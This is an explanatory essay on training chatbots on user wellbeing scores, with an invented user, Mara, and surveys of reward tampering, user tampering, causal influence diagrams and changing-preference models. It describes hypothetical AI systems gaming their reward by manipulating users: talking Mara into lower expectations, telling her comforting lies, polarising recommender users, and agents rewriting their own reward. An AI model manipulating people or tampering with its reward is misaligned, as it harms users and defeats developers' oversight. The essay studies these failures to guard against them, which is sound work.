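# Making People Feel Content Instead of Improving Their Lives: How AI Trained on User Wellbeing Can Go Wrong

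## Wellbeing as a training target and the meaning of wireheading

Developers train conversational AI systems, such as chatbots and AI companions, partly on people's judgements of individual replies. Some researchers now want the training to depend on whether users are doing better weeks or months later. This requires a wellbeing signal, a measurement of a user's wellbeing that serves as a reward in training, such as a mood rating, a life-satisfaction score or an employment record. But a system may be able to raise some of these measurements by changing how people feel about their lives, or how they judge them, without changing the lives themselves. AI safety researchers compare this to wireheading, the direct stimulation of a brain's reward centres. Whether such a change leaves the person worse off depends on what wellbeing is, which philosophers have not settled.

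### How a reward shapes a chatbot

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in a given situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply, so the policy is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible reply. Training adjusts the model's parameters to increase the average reward.

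Nobody can write down a formula for a good reply, so developers usually estimate the reward from people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters look at two candidate replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each reply a score r. A common assumption is that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

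If the scores are equal, each option is equally likely to be chosen, and if A scores two points higher, it is chosen about 88 per cent of the time. The chatbot is then trained to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the developers want. Raters' approval may track helpfulness quite well across the replies that raters saw. It is a much less reliable guide to the replies that training later produces, because training favours whatever scores well, regardless of why it does.

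Mara, an invented user, is unemployed and isolated, and she talks to an assistant on her phone. The app occasionally asks her to rate her life from 0 to 10, and she answers 4. The developers reward the assistant for raising that number, so a later answer of 7 earns it a reward of 3. They hope this will make Mara's life better, but the reward depends only on her answer.

### The case for training on wellbeing

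*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls for wellbeing as a training target, but it proposes something more careful than Mara's assistant. It objects to training on approval because RLHF labels come from a single session and reward whatever seems supportive at that moment, such as agreement, validation or language that saves the user's face. The paper describes a user who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" is reasonable to hear once, but over several weeks it can put off an honest look at the situation, and no rating of a single reply will penalise that. This is a form of sycophancy, which the paper defines as unjustified agreement or endorsement.

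Under one proposal, AI companies would offer at least one mode that users can choose and that developers optimise for long-term wellbeing. Wellbeing here means how far an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over the longer run, rather than their mood during the chat. The proposed measures include two established questionnaires. On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, people rate how far they agree with five general statements about their life. On the PERMA Profiler, they rate their positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The measures also include reduced regret and sustained progress towards the user's goals.

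Anderson and colleagues propose using the two questionnaires to evaluate systems at the level of a whole study, not as direct training signals. Follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation would also be used for evaluation first, and would become training signals only once someone had validated them. The obstacle they see is credit assignment. If Mara feels better in June, it is hard to say which of two hundred replies in April helped. They list several ways around this, each needing more resources than the last. Developers could score single replies for habits that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping a user to live with ambiguity. They could train a model to predict from half a conversation how things will turn out. Or they could compare entire conversations and prefer those that lead to less regret or greater clarity, which would require collecting outcomes from users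 over time.

The caution is sensible but may be hard to maintain. Approval became the standard reward because it is cheap to collect and available immediately. A user's score in a follow-up survey is about the cheapest long-term outcome to collect, so commercial pressure will favor something like Mara's rating.

Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google make a similar case in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026). They use "alignment myopia" to mean treating what users prefer in the moment as a guide to what will benefit them. For each of four facets of wellbeing (cognitive capacity, social health, emotional life, and identity and agency), they compare the immediate value of AI with its possible long-term harms. For example, a companion chatbot can quickly relieve loneliness, and ratings and continued use will reflect that relief but not any loss of patience with the friction of human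 relationships. They concede that such effects are hard to attribute to particular model behaviours, since much else affects users' lives, and that measurement over months is hard to scale.

Their account of recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media and video sites, also shows how the remedy can go wrong. Platforms learned that clicks and likes often didn't reflect users' longer-term interests, and moved to optimising "long-term value". But they mostly measured that value by whether people kept coming back, which was another proxy and could reward addiction.

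Denton and colleagues therefore reject any single fixed conception of long-term welfare as the target. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Positive Alignment*, a paper whose authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They want human flourishing to become a technical target for AI, but warn against systems that treat wellbeing as one objective to maximise, because people should decide for themselves how to live. Mara's assistant is such a system. Its single number makes the problem easy to see, but most of the richer measures in these proposals also rely on what users say about themselves.

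### Feeling, judgement and circumstance

A question about how someone is doing can measure quite different things. Felt wellbeing is how good or bad the person feels, at a moment or over a period. Life satisfaction is their overall judgement of how their life is going, usually given as a number. Life conditions are the facts of their life, such as health, work, relationships and abilities, regardless of how they judge them.

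How people feel often differs from how they rate their lives. Mara might enjoy an evening's conversation and still rate her life a 4 when the app asks. She might start an exhausting job, feel worse every day for a month, and raise her rating to 6 because she can pay the rent. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a woman in labour, who may be in severe pain and extremely happy.

The proposed measures divide along the same lines. The Satisfaction with Life Scale records a judgement. The PERMA Profiler mixes feelings with judgements, and its relationships score is Mara's own report, with no check on whether anyone has called her. Regret is a judgement about a past choice. Progress towards goals could mean a fact about Mara's life, such as the number of job applications she has sent, or her sense that she is getting somewhere. It is the only measure on the list that can readily be taken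 without relying on her opinion, and only if somebody counts the applications. Developers could reward facts of that kind directly, though an employment record has its own weaknesses.

Which of these measurements matters most depends on what wellbeing consists in. Philosophers usually start from three theories:

- Hedonism holds that a life goes well for a person to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. Felt wellbeing is then the whole of the matter.
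- Desire-satisfaction theories hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. If Mara wants friends, a pleasant feeling of being liked does not give her what she wants.
- Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy them or care about them. *Happiness*, a section of a textbook on AI safety, illustrates the idea with a life devoted to one's community, which might be better than a life spent counting blades of grass even if it is less happy.

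According to the life-satisfaction theory, a person's wellbeing is their own favourable judgement of their life as a whole. Under this theory, unlike the others, Mara's rating is a direct report of her wellbeing. Some of the theory's defenders add that the judgement counts only if it is informed and autonomous.

Induced contentment occurs when an assistant makes someone more content without a matching improvement in their life conditions. The term is neutral between theories of wellbeing. In Mara's case, a hedonist will count it as a gain if she really feels better and continues to. An objective-list theorist will give it some credit, since pleasure is normally on the list, but will point out that she still has no friends.

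### Rats, patients and the word "wireheading"

Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* that rats would work when the only reward was a pulse of current in their brains. James Olds had been using a hand-held button to give a rat brief shocks as it wandered around an open enclosure. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), he noticed the rat returning to where it had received the last shock.

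In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), rats pressed a pedal that did nothing about five times an hour or less after the first hour. When the pedal sent current to the posterior hypothalamus, they commonly pressed it around 5,000 times an hour, and 7,000 times when the current went to a site in the midbrain. To reach the pedal, rats crossed a grid that shocked their feet, and they put up with more pain than rats that had gone a day without food would bear for a meal. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. But rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down markedly when Olds let them continue all day, as if they had had enough.

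In popular versions of the story, the rats press the lever until they die of hunger or thirst. Some later experiments did find that rats chose stimulation over food to the point of starvation. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* disputes the lesson people drew from those experiments. It reports that rats given continuous stimulation of a reward pathway for up to six weeks lost weight at first, stabilised within three weeks and then gained steadily. But these rats did not have to choose between a lever and food. Their recovery is good evidence that stimulation does not abolish the drive to eat, and weaker evidence about what a rat does when it controls the stimulation itself.

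The psychiatrist Robert Heath gave human patients a button that stimulated their own brains. His best-known patient, B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man. Heath was trying to treat the man's depression and end his attraction to men, and doctors now regard the second aim as unethical. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* reports that the man stimulated himself about 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested vigorously when it ended. Heath wrote that the current made the man feel pleasure and warmth, but the published reports do not quote the patient saying so. Doctors later stimulated the nucleus accumbens, part of the same reward system, in people with depression. Most of them could not tell whether the current was on, although one man abruptly decided to visit Cologne Cathedral. Many neuroscientists now distinguish "wanting" from "liking" and suspect that most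 of these electrodes produced wanting. If so, the rats are a better model of compulsive app use than of contentment.

The word "wireheading" comes from science fiction. In Larry Niven's 1969 story "Death by Ecstasy", a wirehead is someone who feeds electric current into their own pleasure centre through an implant. AI researchers have used the term for two different failures.

In one sense of wireheading, an agent takes control of its own reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines wireheading as manipulation of the measurement process, and classes it as a kind of reward hacking, which is scoring well without doing the intended task. *AIXIjs* (2017) gives a toy example in which an agent moves around a grid collecting rewards. One tile lets the agent alter its own sensors so that every later reading shows the largest reward the software can handle,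 about 10^16, which is far more than it could earn by following the rules. Reward tampering is an overlapping term for an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward.

Wireheading can also happen to people. AISafety.info, an introductory website, describes thought experiments in which a powerful AI has the goal "make humans happy" and pursues it by pumping everyone full of heroin. The Alignment Forum's *Wireheading* uses "counterfeit utility" for good feelings that fail to realise what people value. It acknowledges that existing brain stimulation may produce more motivation than pleasure, but says there is no apparent reason why another method could not produce real pleasure.

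The two failures overlap when the reward comes from a person. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) analyzes a design in which an agent acts to increase the value that humans assign to their interactions with the environment. Because humans are part of that environment, the agent may be able to score higher by altering them, for instance so that they express more happiness. The book counts this as another form of wireheading. Mara's judgement is likewise part of the measure of her assistant's success. In human-side wireheading, an AI whose reward depends on a person's wellbeing signal raises that signal by acting directly on the person's feelings or judgement.

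That definition doesn't require a wire or a drug. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) describes wireheading that happens within the user, as an AI system's recommendations shift the user's preferences until the user gradually loses control over their own future. The paper argues that this can happen even when the system's rewards match the person's true interests. Mara's case doesn't depend on such a strong claim, because her assistant's reward is only a number she reports.

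In the conversational version of wireheading, the assistant raises Mara's rating by talking to her. Over some weeks it might tell her that careers are overrated, that plenty of people her age see nobody from one weekend to the next, and that a quiet life is a kind of freedom. She comes to agree, and rates her life 7. This is much milder than an electrode. Mara can argue back or close the app, some of what she hears may be true, and a kind friend might have told her the same things. But she still has no job and nobody to see. If she had found work and made two friends over the same period, she might also have answered 7, and the assistant would have earned the same reward of 3.

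## Why a wellbeing score can reward changing the user's judgement

Mara's assistant earns the same reward whether she finds work or stops minding that she has none. That alone does not mean it will learn to talk her out of wanting work. The case for expecting human-side wireheading from a system like hers has six premises:

1. Training changes the assistant so that the expected wellbeing signal rises.
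2. The signal depends on the user's life conditions, but also on the user's beliefs about them, evaluative standards, mood and way of reporting.
3. The assistant can influence the beliefs, the standards, the mood and the reporting.
4. Influencing them is sometimes cheaper than improving life conditions, in that it brings more expected points for the same number of conversations.
5. Training finds the cheaper way.
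6. The resulting rise is not an improvement in the user's life, or not fully one.

Evaluative standards are the expectations and comparisons people use to judge their life conditions. Mara might rate the same week differently depending on whether she compares herself with a sister who is a doctor or with other people who are out of work.

### What the premises rest on

The first five premises are empirical. The opening one is nearly a description of reinforcement learning, though training in practice only pushes the signal upwards and may stop well short of the highest reward available. It is also fairly safe to say that ratings depend on more than life conditions. A rough formula for a life-satisfaction score would be

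rating = judgement(what Mara believes about her life, her standards) + effect of her mood + effect of how she reports

Mara's life conditions affect her rating only indirectly, mostly through what she believes. A job, for example, changes her answer once she knows she has it.

The reporting term can move a signal by itself. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations with users of a mental-health chatbot. When they selected replies that would win users' agreement and appreciation, the users' messages showed fewer signs of distress. The messages also got shorter, and they concluded that the simulated users were disclosing less rather than doing better.

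Using a questionnaire that psychologists have validated does not help much either. In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) explain the difference between observing a variable and setting it with the example of a farmer's sprinkler. Finding the sprinkler running gives the farmer a clue to the season, unless the farmer turned it on. Similarly, a rating of 7 may reveal a lot about a person's life when nobody is trying to influence that person, but it reveals less once a system is rewarded for producing 7s.

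Denton and colleagues review evidence that repeated conversations with AI can change users' emotional baseline and what they expect of other people. Some of these changes, such as losing patience with human company, would lower a wellbeing score. But if an assistant can influence users' judgement at all, the reward favours whichever direction raises the score. Experiments on Facebook feeds and chatbot conversations have tested such influence on real users.

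The sixth premise is philosophical. Observation can establish that Mara still has no job, but not whether being content without one makes her life better. Hedonists and objective-list theorists disagree about that. The premise is still easier to defend for some routes than for others. For example, her life hasn't improved under any theory of wellbeing if her rating rises only because she has started rounding up to please the assistant.

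The weaker conclusion from these premises is that an assistant could earn more reward by making users feel content without improving their lives, and that the reward would not penalize this. It requires only that the signal depends on the user's judgement and that the assistant can influence that judgement. The stronger conclusion is that an assistant trained on the reward will actually do this. It also requires that changing the user's judgement raises the reward more easily than improving the user's life does, and that training leads the assistant to that strategy.

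### Drawing the routes to the reward

Causal influence diagrams are a tool for working out what a reward gives a system reason to control. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) develops a version in which a square stands for the agent's decision, a diamond for the quantity it maximises, and circles for everything else that matters. An arrow from one shape to another means that the first may causally affect the second, except that arrows into the square show what the agent knows when it decides.

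One example is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. Its choice of posts affects clicks in two ways. People click on what interests them, but the posts also change their opinions, which affect what they click on later. The designers want the system to show posts that suit the user's interests, and they don't want it to polarise users to make their clicks more predictable. But the system is rewarded for clicks either way. For instance, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system could earn more by first showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

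The formal idea is an instrumental control incentive. Write U for the total reward and X for something the agent might influence, such as Mara's standards. X_d is the value X would take if the agent made decision d. There is an incentive to control X if, for every optimal policy and some decision d,

E[U with X set to X_d, given what the agent knows] ≠ E[U, given what the agent knows]

Suppose the assistant already gives the reply with the highest expected reward. Now suppose it could also choose a second reply that affected only Mara's standards, while everything else still followed from the first. If that would change its expected reward, the assistant has an incentive to influence her standards. *Agent Incentives* proves that a diagram allows such an incentive for a variable X exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to the reward.

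Mara's diagram has at least five such chains:

- reply → her job search → her work and friendships → her beliefs about her life → rating
- reply → her beliefs about her life → rating
- reply → her standards → rating
- reply → her mood → rating
- reply → her way of reporting → rating

Her age may also affect her rating, but no arrow leads from the reply to her age, so the assistant can have no incentive to change it.

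A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another. If the app stopped asking Mara to rate her life and asked how many people she had met that week, a cautious researcher might still draw an arrow from her standards to her answer, even though her standards would make little difference to it. To show that an incentive exists, researchers also need evidence from outside the diagram about how much Mara's standards affect her ratings.

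The strong conclusion has two further limits. The diagrams contain no quantities, so, as *Agent Incentives* acknowledges, they cannot show which of two incentives is stronger. An incentive also matters mainly for a system capable enough to act on it, and Everitt and colleagues leave open how capable that is. Acting on an incentive might take sophisticated causal reasoning, but a system might also find a working tactic by chance and repeat it without understanding why it works.

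### Tampering with the reward function and with its input

The same paper uses the diagrams to separate two kinds of reward tampering. It divides the process that produces a reward into the reward function, which turns information into a number, and the input, which is the information the function receives.

Tampering with the reward function is easiest to see in the paper's toy world, a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. Its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area, and its reward at each step is

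reward = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers intend a to be 1 and b to be −1. At the start these values are wrong, and the agent earns points for rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects both values. But the grid also has two squares that switch a or b between 1 and −1 whenever the agent steps on them. An agent that maximises its reward will use them to set both values to 1, then collect both rocks and diamonds.

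Developers often train a reward function on human feedback, so Everitt and colleagues also count influencing that feedback as tampering with the function. In one of their imagined cases, an agent receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, which gives it the maximum reward all the time.

In input tampering, the agent changes the information its reward is based on but leaves the reward rule unchanged. In a second version of the grid, the agent earns a point for each diamond its camera shows, and it can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to the lens to earn points for fake ones. Another example in the paper is a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

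Mara's judgement plays the role of the reward function. When the assistant persuades her that careers are overrated, she knows as much about her life as before, but she now rates the same life a 7 because she judges it by a different rule. Lowering her standards therefore resembles tampering with the reward function. It also resembles tampering with feedback, because the developers use her ratings to train the assistant.

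Giving her false beliefs about her situation is closer to input tampering. Suppose the assistant falsely tells her that her old colleagues often ask after her. She still thinks a good life has friends in it, but she gives a higher score because she now believes she has some.

Telling a user that many people her age see nobody all week can change the comparison she makes when she judges her own life. If the claim is false, it also gives her a false belief about other people, and she lowers her standards because of it.

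Mood is hard to place in this scheme. If the app asks Mara how she feels, her mood is what the developers want to know about, and cheering her up is at least part of the task. If the app asks how her life is going, a good mood can raise her answer without changing her standards or beliefs. That looks like interference with the function's output, which Everitt and colleagues group with tampering with the function. But Mara may also take her good mood as a sign that her life is going well, in which case it works more like a misleading input. A change in how she reports is a clearer case of interference with the output.

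A more important difference between Mara and a computer program is that her standards directly affect the world outside the agent. The paper's repairs for tampering with the reward function mostly assume that the function is private, meaning that it has no such effect. If Mara decides that careers are overrated, she may stop applying for jobs, and then her life conditions get worse while her rating goes up.

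*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) argues that the problem needs separate treatment in much the same systems as the click example. It describes two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, while Bob clicks because his friends are in the cover photos. The recommender cannot tell them apart, yet they will respond differently to an article about national politics. Their responses depend on interests that the system never observes but can still change through what it recommends. The paper calls changing a user in this way to earn more reward "user tampering", and finds that existing remedies for reward tampering do not adequately prevent it.

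Whether something counts as tampering also depends on what the system was supposed to do. Everitt and colleagues define tampering with the reward function as influencing it in a way that breaks the conditions under which the designers expected it to match the one they intended. Unless those conditions are specified, along with which part of the world counts as the reward function, the grid contains only an agent stepping on squares and some numbers changing. If the developers meant the assistant to help Mara find work and company, then lowering her standards is tampering. If she had asked for help in worrying less about being unemployed, the same conversation might be the intended task. If the developers wanted only a higher rating, no way of raising it, honest or not, would be tampering. Calling the conversation tampering therefore doesn't show that Mara is worse off. That claim still depends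 on the sixth premise.

### How the cheaper route can change

We can compare the incentives in Mara's case using invented numbers. Suppose ten sessions of help with her job search give her a 30 per cent chance of finding work, which would raise her rating by 2 points. The frustration of those sessions lowers her rating by 0.1 in total. If the assistant instead spends ten sessions lowering her expectations, each session raises her rating by 0.1.

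| | Job help | Lowering expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 |
| Job help works 60% of the time | 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 60% of the induced contentment fades before the rating | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Under the original assumptions, lowering her expectations earns twice as much reward. The ranking reverses if the chance of finding work is above 55 per cent, or if more than half of the resulting contentment fades before the app asks its question. So the strong conclusion depends on facts that vary from user to user, such as the local job market, and on the developers' choices, such as when the app asks.

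Asking later is a less reliable remedy than the table suggests, because the pleasure of having a job could also fade. Anderson and colleagues cite evidence that people get used to changes in their lives and that short-term gains in wellbeing may not last. If both gains faded by half and the frustration remained, job help would be worth 0.2 and lowering expectations 0.5. Asking later favours job help only if the contentment from lowered expectations fades faster than the pleasure of having a job.

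The assistant could also do both, and even when job help is the best single tactic, it may have a strong incentive to lower Mara's expectations as well. Suppose job help works 60 per cent of the time, so that it ranks first, and the assistant has another ten sessions. Using them to lower her expectations would add 1.0 to the reward, but might also weaken her search. Leaving her expectations alone would earn more only if the extra sessions cut her chance of finding work from 60 per cent to below 10.

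Training can also fail to credit earlier sessions for a benefit that comes later. If the app asks for a rating after every session, and training credits each session only with the immediate change in rating, lowering her expectations scores 0.1 each time. Job help scores −0.01 each time until the session in which she gets the job. This training could favour lowering her expectations even when job help would earn more over the full ten sessions.

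Distant outcomes have the opposite problem, because an assistant may learn very little from them in training. When Zhu and colleagues selected replies by whether they would bring simulated users back days later, the predicted return rate rose less than half as much as when they used a weighted mix of signals, many of them more immediate. The long-range predictions differed little between candidate replies. An assistant rewarded only for a rating six months away might learn neither to help Mara nor to lower her expectations. Developers would then be tempted to add quicker signals, and an assistant's influence on mood and judgement often shows up quickly.

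Some evidence suggests that training does find ways to change users' judgement when this raises the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a political recommender that used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. It consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, so that later ones matching their new views would succeed more often. This is evidence against the objection that training is too short-sighted to change people for the sake of later reward. But the researchers designed the simulated users so that their opinions would shift in this way. The simulation therefore shows that an algorithm can exploit such influence, but doesn't measure how much of it exists in real life.

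The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that RLHF may reward language models for manipulating users. It also reports that models can become more persuasive when developers train them explicitly on whether users were convinced. Neither point concerns a life-satisfaction score. Together with the simulation, they make the strong conclusion credible where ratings closely follow conversations and the user's circumstances are hard to change, but they don't show that it holds for wellbeing rewards in general.

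### Closing some routes and keeping one open

A useful wellbeing reward has to respond to what the assistant does, but only through changes in Mara's life conditions. An assistant could learn nothing from a signal it cannot influence at all, such as her date of birth. Developers therefore need to prevent the assistant from affecting the reward in other ways, which is difficult because the different ways overlap. Real news about a job raises Mara's rating through her beliefs, just as a comforting lie does, so developers cannot simply stop her beliefs from affecting the reward.

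Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to remove an agent's incentive to influence chosen parts of the world. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Their method trains the agent on the effect its actions have on the reward, excluding any effect that comes through changes to the delicate part.

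In the simplest illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. The modified agent evaluates its options as if the person will stay put, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the modified agent will still take the short path.

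For Mara, this would mean scoring each reply by the standards she would have developed without the assistant's influence. In the original example, lowering her expectations would then earn nothing, and job help would still earn 0.5. Someone would still have to decide which version of her judgement to use and estimate how it would have developed without the assistant.

A system can still change users' preferences after its incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated recommender, where it slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method is safe only if the side effects of ordinary behaviour are unlikely to be bad, and the researchers admit this is hard to prove. Months of daily conversation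 could change what Mara expects from life even if the assistant wasn't rewarded for the change.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting a system's influence on a person's preferences. Its proposal caps how far the person's expected preferences under the system can differ from those under a baseline policy, and how quickly that difference can grow. If developers could measure shifts in Mara's standards by their effect on her rating, a cap of 0.2 points per session would not stop an assistant that shifts them by 0.1 points per session. A total cap of 0.5 points would stop it after five sessions, making the gain from lowering her expectations equal to the gain from job help. Such a cap might also stop an assistant from helping her give up a standard she would be better off without, such as the belief that anyone without a job has failed.

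## Which of the user's judgements should count when a system can change them

Developers could score Mara's assistant by the standards she would have had without it, her standards on the day she installed the app, her standards at each moment, or the ones she ends up with. The same conversation can score well by one of these and badly by another. Developers choose among them by how they collect ratings, even if they never consider the question.

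*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. But its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than constantly encouraging good habits. So it helps her order fast food, and she ends up truly satisfied. She even approves of how the assistant influenced her, though she might have been horrified by it when she made her original request.

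### A reward function for each state of mind

Reinforcement learning normally assumes a single reward function that stays the same. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind the person could be in. Their model, a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world, such as whether Mara has a job
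- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states, which cover anything in their mind that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions
- A, the actions open to the AI system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a turns world s and cognitive state θ into s′ and θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would give to that step

The fourth part lets the system change the person as well as the world. The fifth part can score any step, including one the person lived through in a different state of mind. Developers can therefore ask what Mara, as she was in April, would think of a conversation in June.

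A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal under every reachable reward function. A reward function is reachable if some policy could lead the person to hold it. If every version of Mara that could result would choose the same policy, nobody has to decide between them. Otherwise, the model doesn't determine which policy is best until someone adds a rule about which version's evaluation counts.

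In practice, R_θ is whatever the best available learning method would infer from the person at the time. Carroll and colleagues expect such methods to mix preferences with mood, temptation and mistaken beliefs, as Mara's rating does.

### How far ahead the system plans

In the paper's main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. The original Bob never wants to see the theories, even if he were to become a believer, but the converted Bob always wants to see them. The case is normatively ambiguous because no policy is best according to both versions of Bob.

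Suppose the system maximises the sum of the rewards Bob gives at each step, in whatever state of mind he then has. The original Bob scores the first attempt to influence him at −100. By the next step he is a believer, and he scores each further attempt at +100. In a mathematically identical example in the appendix, being left alone is worth 10 per step to the original self. With that figure, the totals are:

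| Steps | Always influence | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

The policy of influencing the user scores higher than the other policy from three steps onwards. This would be true even if being left alone were worth nothing, although the two policies would then tie at two steps.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about the horizon, the number of steps over which a system adds up its rewards. It covers finite problems without chance events, in which one action can permanently switch a person from a first reward function to a second. The theorem compares the best long-run average reward per step that the system can achieve without ever switching the person, scored by the first function, with an average it can achieve after the switch, scored by the second. If the average after the switch is higher, then every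 optimal policy switches the person when the horizon is long enough.

This conclusion holds even if the switch loses points at first. Suppose Mara would rate each week 4.5 at best by her present standards and 5 by lower ones. If changing her standards lost the assistant 10 points at the start, the extra half point a week would make up for them in 20 weeks.

A shorter horizon rules out influence that takes many steps or increases the system's reward too late to count, but it also leaves out later harms. Clickbait gets a click now and makes users distrust the recommendations afterwards, so training favours it only when the horizon is short. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, though a longer horizon can also favour building addictive habits.

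Some kinds of influence score higher than leaving the user alone only over medium-length planning horizons. In one appendix example, influencing the user loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points in the third and one fewer in each step after that. Leaving the user alone earns 1 point per step. Influence therefore has the higher total if the system plans 6 to 15 steps ahead, but not over any shorter or longer horizon. Developers would need to know such details about Mara before they could choose a safe horizon, and each kind of influence might require a different one.

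### Eight rules for choosing the judge

Changing the horizon doesn't settle which of the user's evaluations the system should add up. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, using Bob and several other examples. One example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. He isn't pursuing it. His assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate being a poet once he became one.

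For Mara, suppose there are two states of mind she could be in. In one she wants work, as she does now, and in the other she is content without it. These invented numbers show how she would rate the following year, on average, in each state of mind:

| What the assistant does | Mara who wants work | Mara who is content without it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Helps with her job search | 4.5 | 4.9 |
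| Lowers her expectations | 3.5 | 5.0 |

While Mara wants work, she values the chance of a job and would resent being talked out of wanting one. If she became content without work, she would see no benefit in a job, so searching for one would bring her only frustration.

The next table shows what each rule favours. The results for Bob, who starts out unconverted, and Derek, who starts out ambitious, come from the paper. The last column applies the same rules to Mara.

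| Rule | Who scores each step | Bob | Derek | Mara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Convert him | Leave him alone | Lower her expectations |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Convert him | Push him into poetry | Lower her expectations |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Help with the job search |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Help, if she would have gone on wanting work |
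| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the system must not alter how their judgement develops | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Help, if it leaves her standards unaffected |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Leave her alone |
| Privileged reward | One version that the developers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
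| ParetoUD | Every reachable version, none of whom may lose out | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |

### Judging by Mara now or later

The assistant can change the expectations by which Mara judges her weeks. Lowering them leads to a few weeks of resentment, then ratings of 5 for the rest of the year. This is a problem for real-time reward, which seems fair because it relies on Mara's judgement of each week as she lives through it.

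A defender of this rule might argue that if Bob really gets 100 points from every later step, converting him may make his life better. Carroll and colleagues reply that this argument assumes we can add up a person's rewards over time and compare points given by different selves. The original Bob could block his conversion by scoring it at −1,000 instead of −100, but the converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

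This reply works better against ratings than against feelings. A hedonist may think that pleasure is the same kind of thing whenever it occurs, so if Bob's points measured pleasure, we could compare them. But when Mara's rating rises from 4 to 5 because she expects less, the rise partly reflects a change in her scale.

Final reward does not count the earlier self's judgements. This is appealing because people often understand an experience better afterwards, but a system can also influence what they think afterwards. Converting Bob is optimal under this rule even over a single step.

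Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF resembles final reward, because raters compare replies after reading them, when flattery or an authoritative tone may already have swayed them. Mara's app is similar if it asks for a rating after each conversation, because by then she has already heard the assistant's case for expecting less. Scoring each conversation separately would still leave the assistant a reason to make that case.

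### Judging by Mara at the start

Under initial reward, the system would help Mara with her job search, as many people would want, but only because she started out with standards worth keeping. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose developers learn a reward model from a user, Charlie, while he still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

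They call this reward lock-in. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learned his preferences, the system would keep him one and convert him again if he ever recovered. Asking him again every few months might not help, because he would repeat the view the system had been maintaining.

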